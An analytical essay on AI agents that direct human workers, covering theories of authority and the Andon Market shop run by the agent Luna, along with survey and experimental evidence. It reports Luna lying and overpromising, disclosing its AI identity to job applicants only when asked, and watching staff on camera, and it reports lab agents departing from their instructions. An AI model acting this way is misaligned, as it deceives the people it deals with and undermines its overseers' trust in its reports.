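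Three years later, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Retelny, Bernstein and Melissa Valentine, described the limits of this approach in a study of 22 workers in six teams building web applications. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases kept them from changing the plan when the work called for it. For example, a programmer might find that a finished design cannot work and need to reopen a task that the workflow counts as closed. Drawing on older research on organisations, Retelny and colleagues argued that every sufficiently complex goal requires open-ended adaptation. If so, a more detailed workflow would not help, because the plan would still be fixed in advance.

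Six case studies are a small basis for such a general claim, but the claim agrees with Trist's observation that people with one narrow function often cannot deal with disturbances. It also need not conflict with the 2014 success, because turning a sketch into a prototype goes much the same way each time, so a planner can foresee most of the handovers.

Flash organizations, another Stanford project from 2017, gave freelancers roles in a hierarchy and let them propose changes to the tasks and the structure, so workers regained some say in how the work was split. A language-model agent offers another solution, in which a single planner decides how to split the work and continually revises the split.

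### Plans that change as the work goes on

The 2017 argument was about workflows fixed in advance, but an AI agent can revise its plan after every result. If Beth reports that the café is closed, the agent can send Carla to the station instead, without anyone having to reopen the workflow.

It is less clear whether agents do this well with human workers. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that existing methods of decomposition and delegation relied on simple heuristics and could not adapt to changing conditions or deal robustly with unexpected failures. Their framework is meant to address these problems. According to Y Combinator, RentAHuman's projects include an AI-managed laundromat, from which the company hopes to learn how agents coordinate people and recover when operations fail. The experiment is relevant, but its announcement doesn't show that agents can do either well.

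The better evidence comes from laboratories. Zhu and Cai discuss Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4 that designed and partly ran chemistry experiments, including some to improve a palladium-catalysed reaction. Coscientist shows that an agent can use results to choose its next step, though people set the goal and the tools. A 2025 study of AILA, an AI assistant for atomic-force microscopy, was less encouraging. Models that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent with the microscope, and the agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

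Laboratory instruments also return the measurements an agent needs for its next decision, whereas a person hired for a narrow task, such as a courier, returns what the specification asked for. Carla's photo shows the envelope on a desk, but not that the receptionist told her half the tenants had moved out, which might be the most useful thing anyone learned that day. Even an agent that revises its plan often can miss such information if it gave nobody a reason to report it.

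Splitting work has drawbacks even when all the workers are AI agents, which can exchange text freely. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 experiment in which a single agent matched or outperformed several kinds of agent team on multi-step reasoning when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning. In another study, discussions among agents drifted away from the original problem. Zhu and Cai think splitting work is easiest to justify when the parts differ in some real way, such as in permissions, sensors or expertise. Location is also a real difference, so hiring couriers in different parts of a city is easier to justify than cutting one designer's job into five pieces.

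Zhu and Cai find much stronger public evidence that agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. An agent that forgets why it divided the work a certain way, as Mona apparently forgot its old orders at the café, may revise the plan and make it worse.

So continuous replanning probably removes the rigidity that Retelny and colleagues found, but workers still need to see enough to notice problems and report them. Replanning can also make their position less predictable. When the contact for the flyer job changed the meeting point, the requester only had to send a message, while Rogers made a wasted taxi trip. Whether a human or an AI changed the plan makes little difference to the worker.

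Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents should sometimes stop to question an ambiguous request instead of passing it along, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". People can already do this if they know enough about the job and have an incentive to ask. On a site with dozens of registered workers for every opening, a courier who delays a $10 errand to ask questions risks losing it to someone who won't ask. If the agent paid for questions as well as for the photo, Beth might mention that the café closes at four.

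## Formal authority and real authority

A courier who takes a $10 errand agrees only to that errand. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon explained why an employee would agree to something looser. In a sales contract, the two sides settle beforehand what the seller will do and what the buyer will pay. In an employment contract, they settle the wage, and the employer chooses the tasks later. The worker agrees to follow those choices within a certain range, which Simon called the area of acceptance. A shop assistant's range might include serving customers, unpacking stock and sweeping the floor, but not driving the owner's children to school.

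This suits both sides when the employer does not yet know which tasks it will need done and the worker does not much mind which they are. Suppose deliveries arrive on half of all Saturdays, at random. The owner gains $200 from having someone unpack on those days and $200 from having someone serve on the others. An assistant hired only to serve is worth an average of $100 a Saturday, and one who will do either is worth $200. If the assistant wants an extra $20 for each Saturday spent unpacking, raising the wage by $10 every Saturday covers that on average, and the owner is still $90 better off.

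Workers will take orders on these terms without being forced, but they have to guess what the orders will be. Someone who expects reasonable orders can accept a wide range of them, so the range a worker accepts depends partly on who will choose the orders.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. It drops Simon's assumption that an employer with the right to choose would do the choosing. Real authority usually goes with knowledge, so a minister who signs whatever the civil servants draft has formal authority but little real authority.

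### A model of advice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal holds formal authority and a subordinate gives advice. Here the principal can be a business owner and the subordinate an AI agent. They face several options, the best of which is worth 1 to the principal. At least one other would be a disaster, so a principal who knows nothing about the options does not pick at random.

The principal studies the options and learns the best one with probability E. Studying reduces the principal's payoff by E²/2, so each equal increase in E reduces it by more than the last. The adviser learns about the options with probability e and recommends its own favourite. That favourite is also best for the principal with probability a, the share of agreement, and is otherwise worth nothing to the principal.

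A principal who has learned the best option chooses it. One who has not accepts the advice, if there is any, because it is worth a on average and doing nothing is worth zero. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2.

Raising E slightly gives the principal 1 instead of the ae that the adviser would have delivered anyway, a net gain of 1 − ae per unit of E. The extra cost per unit is E. The principal does best where the two are equal, at E = 1 − ae, and so studies less when the adviser is better.

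The table shows what happens when the two agree 90 per cent of the time (a = 0.9).

| Chance that the adviser knows (e) | Principal decides (E) | Adviser decides | Nobody decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 8% | 19% | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 73% | 8% | 0.83 |

The principal keeps the right to overrule the adviser in every row. But as the adviser becomes better informed, with e rising from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of cases the adviser decides rises from 8 to 73 per cent. Disagreement also hurts the principal more, since about 7 per cent of all decisions go to an option that is worthless to the principal, up from less than 1 per cent. The principal is still much better off, because fewer decisions go unmade and there is much less studying to do.

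An owner who approves nearly everything an AI suggests may therefore be acting sensibly. An owner can hand over control voluntarily and profit from it, without being careless or deceived by the AI.

A human adviser's e depends on effort, which is the subject of much of Aghion and Tirole's paper. Subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them have less reason to find anything out, so a boss may gain by interfering less or even by giving up the formal right to decide. An AI agent's e depends more on its abilities and the data it can reach, so the table treats it as given. Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority. Both are likely when one person supervises many fast agents.

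The model leaves out the people who carry out the decision. If the AI's preferred option is good for the owner and miserable for the staff, the model still counts the owner and the AI as agreeing. Combined with Simon's theory, this shows how an AI could direct workers without any recognised right to do so. The workers have agreed to take the owner's orders, and the owner has found it worthwhile to issue the AI's choices as orders.

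### Trust, aims and practice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows how far the adviser's aims agree with its own. Suppose instead that an owner believes a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and that e is 0.9. The owner chooses E = 0.19 and expects a payoff of 0.83, but gets 0.54, no better than with the poorly informed adviser in the table. An owner who knew the true figure would study much harder (E = 0.55) and get 0.60. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the owner has its own answer to compare with only about one recommendation in five. The owner would eventually discover the mistake from bad results if they were easy to measure.

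The model also holds aims fixed. In practice, owners partly learn what they want by running the business, and an owner who knows the customers only through an agent's reports may start to care about whatever those reports measure. The owner and the agent would then agree more, even though the agent served the owner's original purpose no better.

Finally, the theory assumes that studying takes the same effort however little the principal does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator with everything else, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who was experienced before automation may be a beginner again when the machine fails. People also struggle to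 pay attention for more than about half an hour to a process in which little happens. If the designers installed a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator cannot properly check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

A small change to the model shows why an owner might not notice this happening. Suppose lack of practice doubles the cost of studying, from E²/2 to E². While the good adviser (e = 0.9) is at work, the owner's payoff falls only from 0.83 to 0.82. If the adviser then becomes unavailable, an owner who is out of practice gets 0.25 alone, compared with 0.50 for one still in practice. Because the loss barely shows in ordinary results, the owner has little reason to spend time keeping the skill.

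### Who decided what at Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, is a good test of the distinction between formal and real authority. Andon Labs put an agent named Luna in charge of the shop and has described in some detail what the agent did.

Reports differ on when the shop opened and which model runs it. Pirate Wires (2026) says it opened on 1 April 2026, while the Japanese site TechFeed, summarising an article from The Decoder, gives April 2025. Andon Labs published its launch post on 9 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. NBC News, which photographed the founders in the shop, reported that it opened that Friday, 10 April.

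Luna first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* still names that model in August, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes Andon Labs' post of 14 August, names Claude Opus 4.8, as does TechFeed. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by 2 December a screen on the shop's counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". Andon Labs has probably changed the model at least twice, so employees who stayed would have worked for three different managers, all called Luna.

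| Decision | Who has the recognised right | Who decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and profit target | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Products, prices, opening hours | Luna, by delegation | Luna |
| Staff rules | Andon Labs, as employer | Luna, which wrote the handbook |
| Hiring | Andon Labs, as employer | Luna at first; later Andon Labs blocked a hire |
| Schedules | Luna, by delegation | Luna, with employees filling the gaps |
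| Watching the cameras | Andon Labs, as employer | Luna |
| Dismissal | Andon Labs, as employer | Andon Labs' staff and Luna between them |

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to open a physical shop, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. SFist reports that these were its only instructions, and that the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money. Andon Labs itself wanted to see how the agent would behave. Running the shop badly would lose the company money but also produce findings, so it has a reason to let mistakes continue that an ordinary owner would not have.

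Within those limits, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to Blooloop, which cites the launch post. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna described making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turning to "the Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. It gave tinned seafood, greeting cards and art on consignment as examples of orders that nobody had approved. However, Moneywise reports that Luna has "routinely overpromised" and even lied, so Luna's account of its own independence may not be fully reliable.

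Luna also wrote that if the shop fails, "it's my failure". But Andon Labs would lose the money and the employees might lose their jobs, while it is unclear what Luna would lose.

The right to hire is split more awkwardly between Luna and Andon Labs. The Next Web reports that Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. But the employees' contracts are with Andon Labs. Fortune reports that the company guarantees their pay and legal protections, and quotes its promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "for now".

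Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Disclosure may well have those effects, which is the best argument for it. In Simon's account, workers decide how wide a range of orders to accept by considering who will give them. Applicants who would have withdrawn on learning that the manager was an AI were denied that choice.

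Luna drew up the schedules too. The day after the opening it lost the schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also once approved shifts on seven days in a row, which may have broken California's labour law. Andon Labs had delegated the decision to Luna, but TechFeed points out that the company, as the employer, would be liable for any violation.

Luna's tools for running the shop include the security cameras. SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right—and Where It Falls Dangerously Short* (2026) describes Luna reviewing footage of an employee, and the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists surveillance of workers among the system's problems. Employers can usually watch their shop floors, but at Andon Market the employer gave that power to a system that also sets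 the hours and judges the work.

The employees had much less authority. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy two mugs. Customers pay by picking up a corded telephone and telling Luna what they want, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty was the only one present who knew what they wanted and could hand it to them, but could not take cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. According to The Next Web, the purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

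### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which was, as far as the company knew, the first time an AI boss had done so. The dismissal took place in July, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of Time magazine's report.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook six days before hiring. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. TechFeed reports that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Other problems included personal snacks charged to the company card, ignored instructions and unexplained absences from the shop floor.

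After some weeks, Andon Labs' staff stepped in. They asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", The Star reports. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning, which TechFeed describes as spoken and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as formal.

The staff then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place and had not helped. Luna reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, spending, ignored instructions and unreliability, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had thought it best to break the news in a conversation, which meant that a person had to do it.

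Accounts conflict over the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. 凤凰网 reports that Andon Labs' staff had held the earlier conversations in person. According to TechFeed, an earlier Andon Labs post counted 27 unexcused late arrivals under Luna and Mona, the agent at its Stockholm café, and no warnings from either. Luna may have given informal reminders while the staff held formal talks, which would fit most of these accounts, but none of them confirms this. If the staff did give the formal warnings, they were already doing part of the manager's job.

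Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee needed a person's confirmation, so Andon Labs had formal authority over the dismissal, but real authority is harder to assign. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the company says it would intervene only if the AI made an illegal or unethical decision. A reviewer who applies that rule does not consider whether dismissal is the best choice, so the recommendation is close to final. If Luna had insisted on the two-week improvement plan, the employee might have kept the job.

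But the staff initiated the decision. They noticed the pattern, chose when to raise it, suggested that the employee might not fit and supplied the fact that changed Luna's conclusion. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser has real authority because it knows something the principal does not. In this case the principal knew more than the adviser and could probably have predicted the answer to its question. It is therefore too strong to say that an AI fired someone, although Luna did weigh the record and put its conclusion in writing. Some laws restrict dismissal by software alone, and whether they would cover a case like this depends on what counts as "alone".

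The story also warrants caution because Andon Labs chose to tell it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. The dismissal did bring the company publicity, and its own staff had started the process. But the company also published the prompts, which make its claim less impressive, and a firm interested only in headlines could have left them out.

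### Replaying the decisions

Andon Labs then gave the same scenario to seven AI models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time, and that the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. Somebody on X guessed that GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, would not have fired anyone. Andon Labs then tested GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

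Three runs per model on a single case are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that the result was not peculiar to Luna. They also test the easier half of the problem, which is judging a fairly clear case with the handbook and the full record available. Luna had gone wrong earlier, by failing to bring up the case at all.

The Star quotes Petersson as saying that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He does not think the experiment showed AI to be harsher on employees, but he worries about later models because developers are increasingly training them to pursue goals ruthlessly. The replays only weakly support that worry, because a model that applies a written rule consistently is not necessarily ruthless. An employee with a reasonable excuse might prefer it to a manager who plays favourites. The model would become ruthless if it also wrote the rules to suit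 the profit target, which Luna had the authority to do.

Luna's search for a replacement gives clearer evidence of who was in control. One applicant's record raised several doubts, including frequent job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant anyway and treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the last employee, the models in 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. In the actual shop, Luna could not reach any referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models did the same in 17 of 21 replays.

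Andon Labs finally required at least one referee to respond before the applicant could be hired. None did, and the applicant did not get the job. The company had overruled Luna's recommendation, which it never had to do over the dismissal. A formal right is more than a formality when its holder uses it against the adviser's wishes. But to use it, the company itself had to look into the application, and an owner with 50 shops would have less time for that.

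### Working for Luna and Mona

One of the remaining employees, who had worked at the shop part-time since it opened, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, since he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna was not running the shop profitably. According to 凤凰网, other employees also described Luna as a relaxed manager and said it had told them not to worry too much about being late.

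The shop's account fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, though some of the difference must have gone on fitting out the shop and buying stock. Petersson thought lenient management and poor business judgement might both have contributed to the fall. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. In September, according to the headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a visitor from the news site SFGATE found no customers and nothing useful to buy. KQED's photograph from December shows $26,247.21 on the counter screen. Nothing on the screen explains the figure, but if it is the balance, the shop had lost more than half its remaining money since August.

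Better software may fix some of this. The Next Web reports that a newer model with better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks at Project Vend, the trial shop that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, although the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors.

Improving Luna could be bad for the contented employee. Because Luna is inattentive, the staff have real authority over how and how fast they work, but nobody granted it to them formally. That authority depends on Luna forgetting its own handbook, and Andon Labs can replace the model behind Luna without asking the staff. The shop's losses also give the company a reason to want a stricter manager.

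Mona, the agent at the café in Stockholm, was just as lenient. TechFeed reports that the two agents received 26 requests for time off between them and approved every one. But the café's employees have more knowledge that their agent lacks. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones that kept spoiling. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that shows customers the strangest orders.

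Mona had the authority to plan the food, but it could not carry out a plan that the baristas knew to be impossible, which gave them some real authority over what the café served. Andon Market sells books, candles and mugs, which need little expert handling, and the employee who met the two doctors could not complete a sale without Luna. This difference in staff authority appears to come more from the work and what staff were permitted to do than from the agents, although two small businesses are limited evidence.

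The baristas' authority had limits too. They could stop Mona from cooking the eggs but not from buying them, and they learned of each mistake when the delivery arrived. Each time they explain something about the kitchen, they also give Mona information it could use to manage without their advice, if it remembers. Taylor's planning department had to send people with stopwatches to collect that kind of knowledge.

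## What is known about people directed by software

Luna and Mona have managed only a handful of people, and for less than a year. Most evidence about people directed by software comes from workplaces such as warehouses and ride-hailing companies, where role inversion is at most partial.

### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use software to control workers. It uses an older division of control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and identifies two mechanisms for each.

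| Form of control | Mechanism | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Shows only some information and allows only some actions | Uber narrows drivers' choice of rides |
| Direction | Recommending | Steers workers towards the choice the employer prefers | Uber pressed drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Evaluation | Recording | Collects detailed data on behaviour, often in real time | A warehouse scanner logs each search of a wrong bin |
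| Evaluation | Rating | Combines scores from customers and others | Passengers rate their drivers |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers quickly and finds others | Platforms deactivate drivers whose average rating is low |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives immediate rewards for the behaviour the employer wants | Surge pricing raises fares in busy areas |

The categories overlap. Kellogg and colleagues discuss surge pricing under "recommending" because it draws drivers to where passengers are waiting, but the higher fare is also a reward.

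Software can combine several mechanisms for directing workers. At one large warehouse company, a handheld scanner recorded lateness and wasted searches, and a program turned the records into a score for each worker. If the score stayed low, the program alerted a manager, who would redirect the worker. Small time savings add up for large employers. The delivery company UPS estimated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million.

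Taylor's supervisors also timed people, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that software can record more than a supervisor could, respond at once and involve outsiders such as passengers. They also argue that workers find the software harder to understand. Amazon's storage software is an example. Older warehouses kept similar items together, so pickers, who collect the goods for each order, could learn the layout. Amazon's software puts an item wherever there is space, so pickers cannot work out where anything is. When the software broke down, they had no way to find items. This kind of work gives them little chance to gain the knowledge that could bring them real authority.

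Workers who do have such knowledge may still not prevail when they disagree with the software. At one telecommunications company, software recommended which customers salespeople should approach but gave no reasons. The salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the recommendations, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually dismissed many of them.

### How common it is

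The highest reported rates of algorithmic management come from managers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firms used at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and Japan's figure was 40 per cent.

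The definition is very broad and includes any firm that uses software to draw up shifts or record working hours, with or without AI. Countries differ more sharply in their use of stronger tools. About 90 per cent of American firms used software to evaluate workers, compared with 35 per cent in the four European countries and 11 per cent in Japan. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), which gives the trade unions' view of the same survey, 55 per cent of American firms monitored workers' conversations, against 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan.

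*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) presents a survey of workers that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* gives the number of respondents as 70,316. In the survey, 24 per cent of workers reported that software automatically allocated their working hours, 21 per cent that it allocated their tasks, and 37 per cent that it monitored their hours. Only 2 per cent were subject to strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management.

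The two surveys cover different countries and ask different questions. A manager whose firm has scheduling software in one department can truthfully say that the firm uses it, even if most of the staff never encounter it, so the workers' survey is the better guide to how many people software directs. It also shows large differences within Europe, with software assigning tasks to 40 per cent of workers in Poland.

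Software controls workers more tightly on online work platforms. In a survey reported in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of platform workers said software constantly tracked their time, and half said it monitored their screens. Eurofound reported that more than 40 per cent faced a combination of surveillance, game-like incentives and restricted autonomy. None of these surveys counts people who work for an AI agent that itself splits up the work.

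### Karasek's model

Software that draws up a rota affects a job very differently from software that times every movement. Robert Karasek's 1979 model helps to separate the two. It describes jobs by their demands and by the control they give the worker. Demands include the amount of work, its speed and any conflicting requirements. Control combines discretion with the chance to use and develop skills.

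| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain: a picker working against a timer | Active: a surgeon |
| Low demands | Passive: a night watchman | Low strain: a repairer who plans the day |

Karasek predicted the most exhaustion and depression in high-strain jobs, and the most learning in active ones. Many researchers also take the model to mean that control protects people from the effects of demands. If it does, letting a warehouse picker choose the order of the work would help most in the rush before Christmas, whereas if demands and control act separately, the choice would help about equally all year.

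Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes reviewed two decades of research in 1999 and found considerable support for the prediction that people in high-strain jobs have the worst psychological well-being. The evidence that control reduces the effect of job demands was much less consistent. Many of the studies asked people about their jobs and their moods at the same time, and someone who is already depressed may describe an ordinary job as unbearable.

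Research on heart disease partly avoids this problem, because it follows healthy people for years and relies on medical records. In 2012, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies. People in high-strain jobs were 23 per cent more likely to develop coronary heart disease. If job strain causes the difference, it accounts for about 3.4 per cent of cases, far fewer than smoking does.

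Later versions of the model also account for support from other people. World Commerce Review's *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs* weighs demands such as work intensity and emotional load against resources that include autonomy, social support and feedback.

On this account, software should do most harm where it speeds up the work and takes away workers' choices. It may do little harm where it only assigns tasks in a job that never allowed much choice. Andon Market's staff had few customers and a forgetful manager, so this account would also predict that they found the job easy.

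### Intensity, injury and lost autonomy

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, a 2026 analysis of the Joint Research Centre's survey, supports the first of these predictions in part of Europe. It links some forms of monitoring and algorithmic management to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost entirely in central and eastern member states. In western member states, job quality was generally no better or worse under these practices.

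The researchers infer that labour market institutions prevent much of the damage. That is plausible, since the same software can be used to run a negotiated rota or a punishing one. But the regions also differ in their industries, wages and mix of jobs, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule out those differences as the explanation. Social Europe's *Digitalisation and job quality* has a similar problem. It finds that people whose work is influenced by computers work longer days and weeks and are more likely to work in their free time. The software may lengthen the hours, or employers who expect long hours may be keener to buy it.

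Tech Brew (2020) reported that several couriers for Ele.me and Meituan, two Chinese food delivery platforms, said the app directed them to speed or drive against traffic to meet its targets. Couriers in this position must either break the law or be late. Their accounts show how a target can become dangerous, but they do not establish how many people are injured as a result.

The best-known injury figures concern Amazon. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that the company's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study that connected the speed of work with injuries. Amazon disputed the report. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in many ways, including their robots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of software that sets the pace.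 It does fit what Karasek's model predicts for work with high demands and little control.

### The Alibaba experiment

An experiment can separate the effects of software from those of everything else about a workplace. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a Chinese warehouse in the online retailer Alibaba's network. Half of the pickers received their lists of items from a person, while the other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a machine.

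Pickers in the machine group rated the assignment process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. They also worked between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent faster, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers produced similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* notes that the main experiment had only 50 workers, although they completed nearly 4,500 lists.

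An algorithm in fact set the lists for both groups, and the lists were equally difficult, so the experiment tested the effect of believing that software assigns the work, not whether software assigns it better. The most likely explanation is that workers thought a person handing out lists might play favourites, since the largest gains came from those who cared most about fairness.

Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table. The person handing out lists was as new to them as the machine was, and no third group kept using the pile. The difference between the groups may therefore have arisen because the machine encouraged one group or because the person handing out lists annoyed the other.

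It is also unclear how much the workers benefited. They felt fairly treated, which matters in itself. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that the warehouse paid them by the hour, so the faster group did about a sixth more work for the same wage. In Karasek's terms, the demands on them rose without any increase in their control.

### What people imagine and what they experience

People often dislike the idea of an AI manager. In a survey of 488 people in the United Kingdom, 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants or AI co-workers (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024, *Toward human-centered AI management*).

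The same researchers then hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to take a personality test lasting about 15 minutes. They told some participants that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and told the rest that a researcher would. The verdict decided who got a $1.30 bonus. Both kinds of judge used the same criteria, but the researchers deliberately gave a wrong verdict to about half of the 363 people who came back the next day.

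The kind of manager made no significant difference. About 64 per cent of each group took the test seriously, and the groups reported similar motivation, perceived fairness and willingness to do such a task again. Serious workers who lost the bonus felt badly treated whichever kind of manager had supposedly judged them. A second kind of statistical analysis favoured the absence of a difference by more than 14 to 1 on most measures, which suggests that the study was not simply too small to find one.

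Dong and colleagues suggest that people predict their own reactions poorly and that alarming news stories influence their answers. Differences between the two samples could also matter. The survey respondents were a cross-section of the British public who were asked about managers in general, while the people hired for the experiment already took small jobs from strangers through a website and had no relationship with a human manager to lose.

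Even if workers react the same way to human and AI managers, they may not receive the same treatment from both. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players each made three attempts to craft an iron pickaxe while a manager watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

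Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI manager that followed rules designed by people paid 18 cents. The AI's workers still felt no less fairly treated and stayed just as motivated. People under a human manager felt wronged when they got a lower rating than they had given themselves, but under the rule-based AI, workers' sense of fairness depended much less on the rating. Dong and colleagues attribute this to people being slower to take offence at a machine.

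Players rated themselves intermediate 61 per cent of the time and advanced 31 per cent of the time, which would have paid them about 28 cents a round. The human managers therefore paid close to what players thought they deserved, while the AI paid much less and rated almost nobody as advanced.

A second AI manager, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, cut pay by about 60 per cent, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. The experiment cannot show whether the size of the cut or the way the AI judged players caused the drop. Players also could not talk to one another, so nobody could find out that someone else was earning 50 cents.

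### Writing for a machine

Workers may also do the job differently when an AI judges it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would assess the results. The best 30 per cent of captions for each picture earned a dollar.

| | Judged by a person | Judged by ChatGPT |
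|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from people, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People wrote more for ChatGPT than for a person, but spent less time writing and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests that they were getting outside help, perhaps from an AI. Almog and colleagues also conclude that the quality was lower, because among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those written for a person.

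That comparison holds caption length constant, which removes part of the AI judge's effect, because the choice of judge affected length and longer captions tended to be better. Without that adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. The experiment clearly shows that people worked differently for an AI, but it is weaker evidence that they worked worse.

Employers might accept some loss of quality to save money. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, plus a day of programming, while three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

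*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a 2021 field experiment, found that AI improved the feedback employees received, which raised their productivity, but telling them that the feedback came from AI lowered it. At the Alibaba warehouse, believing that an algorithm was involved raised productivity. The pickers only received lists, while the employees in the feedback study were told how well they worked, and people may object more to being evaluated by a machine than to being instructed by one. The Mechanical Turk result does not fit that explanation, though, because the algorithm there also evaluated people.

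### What the managers knew

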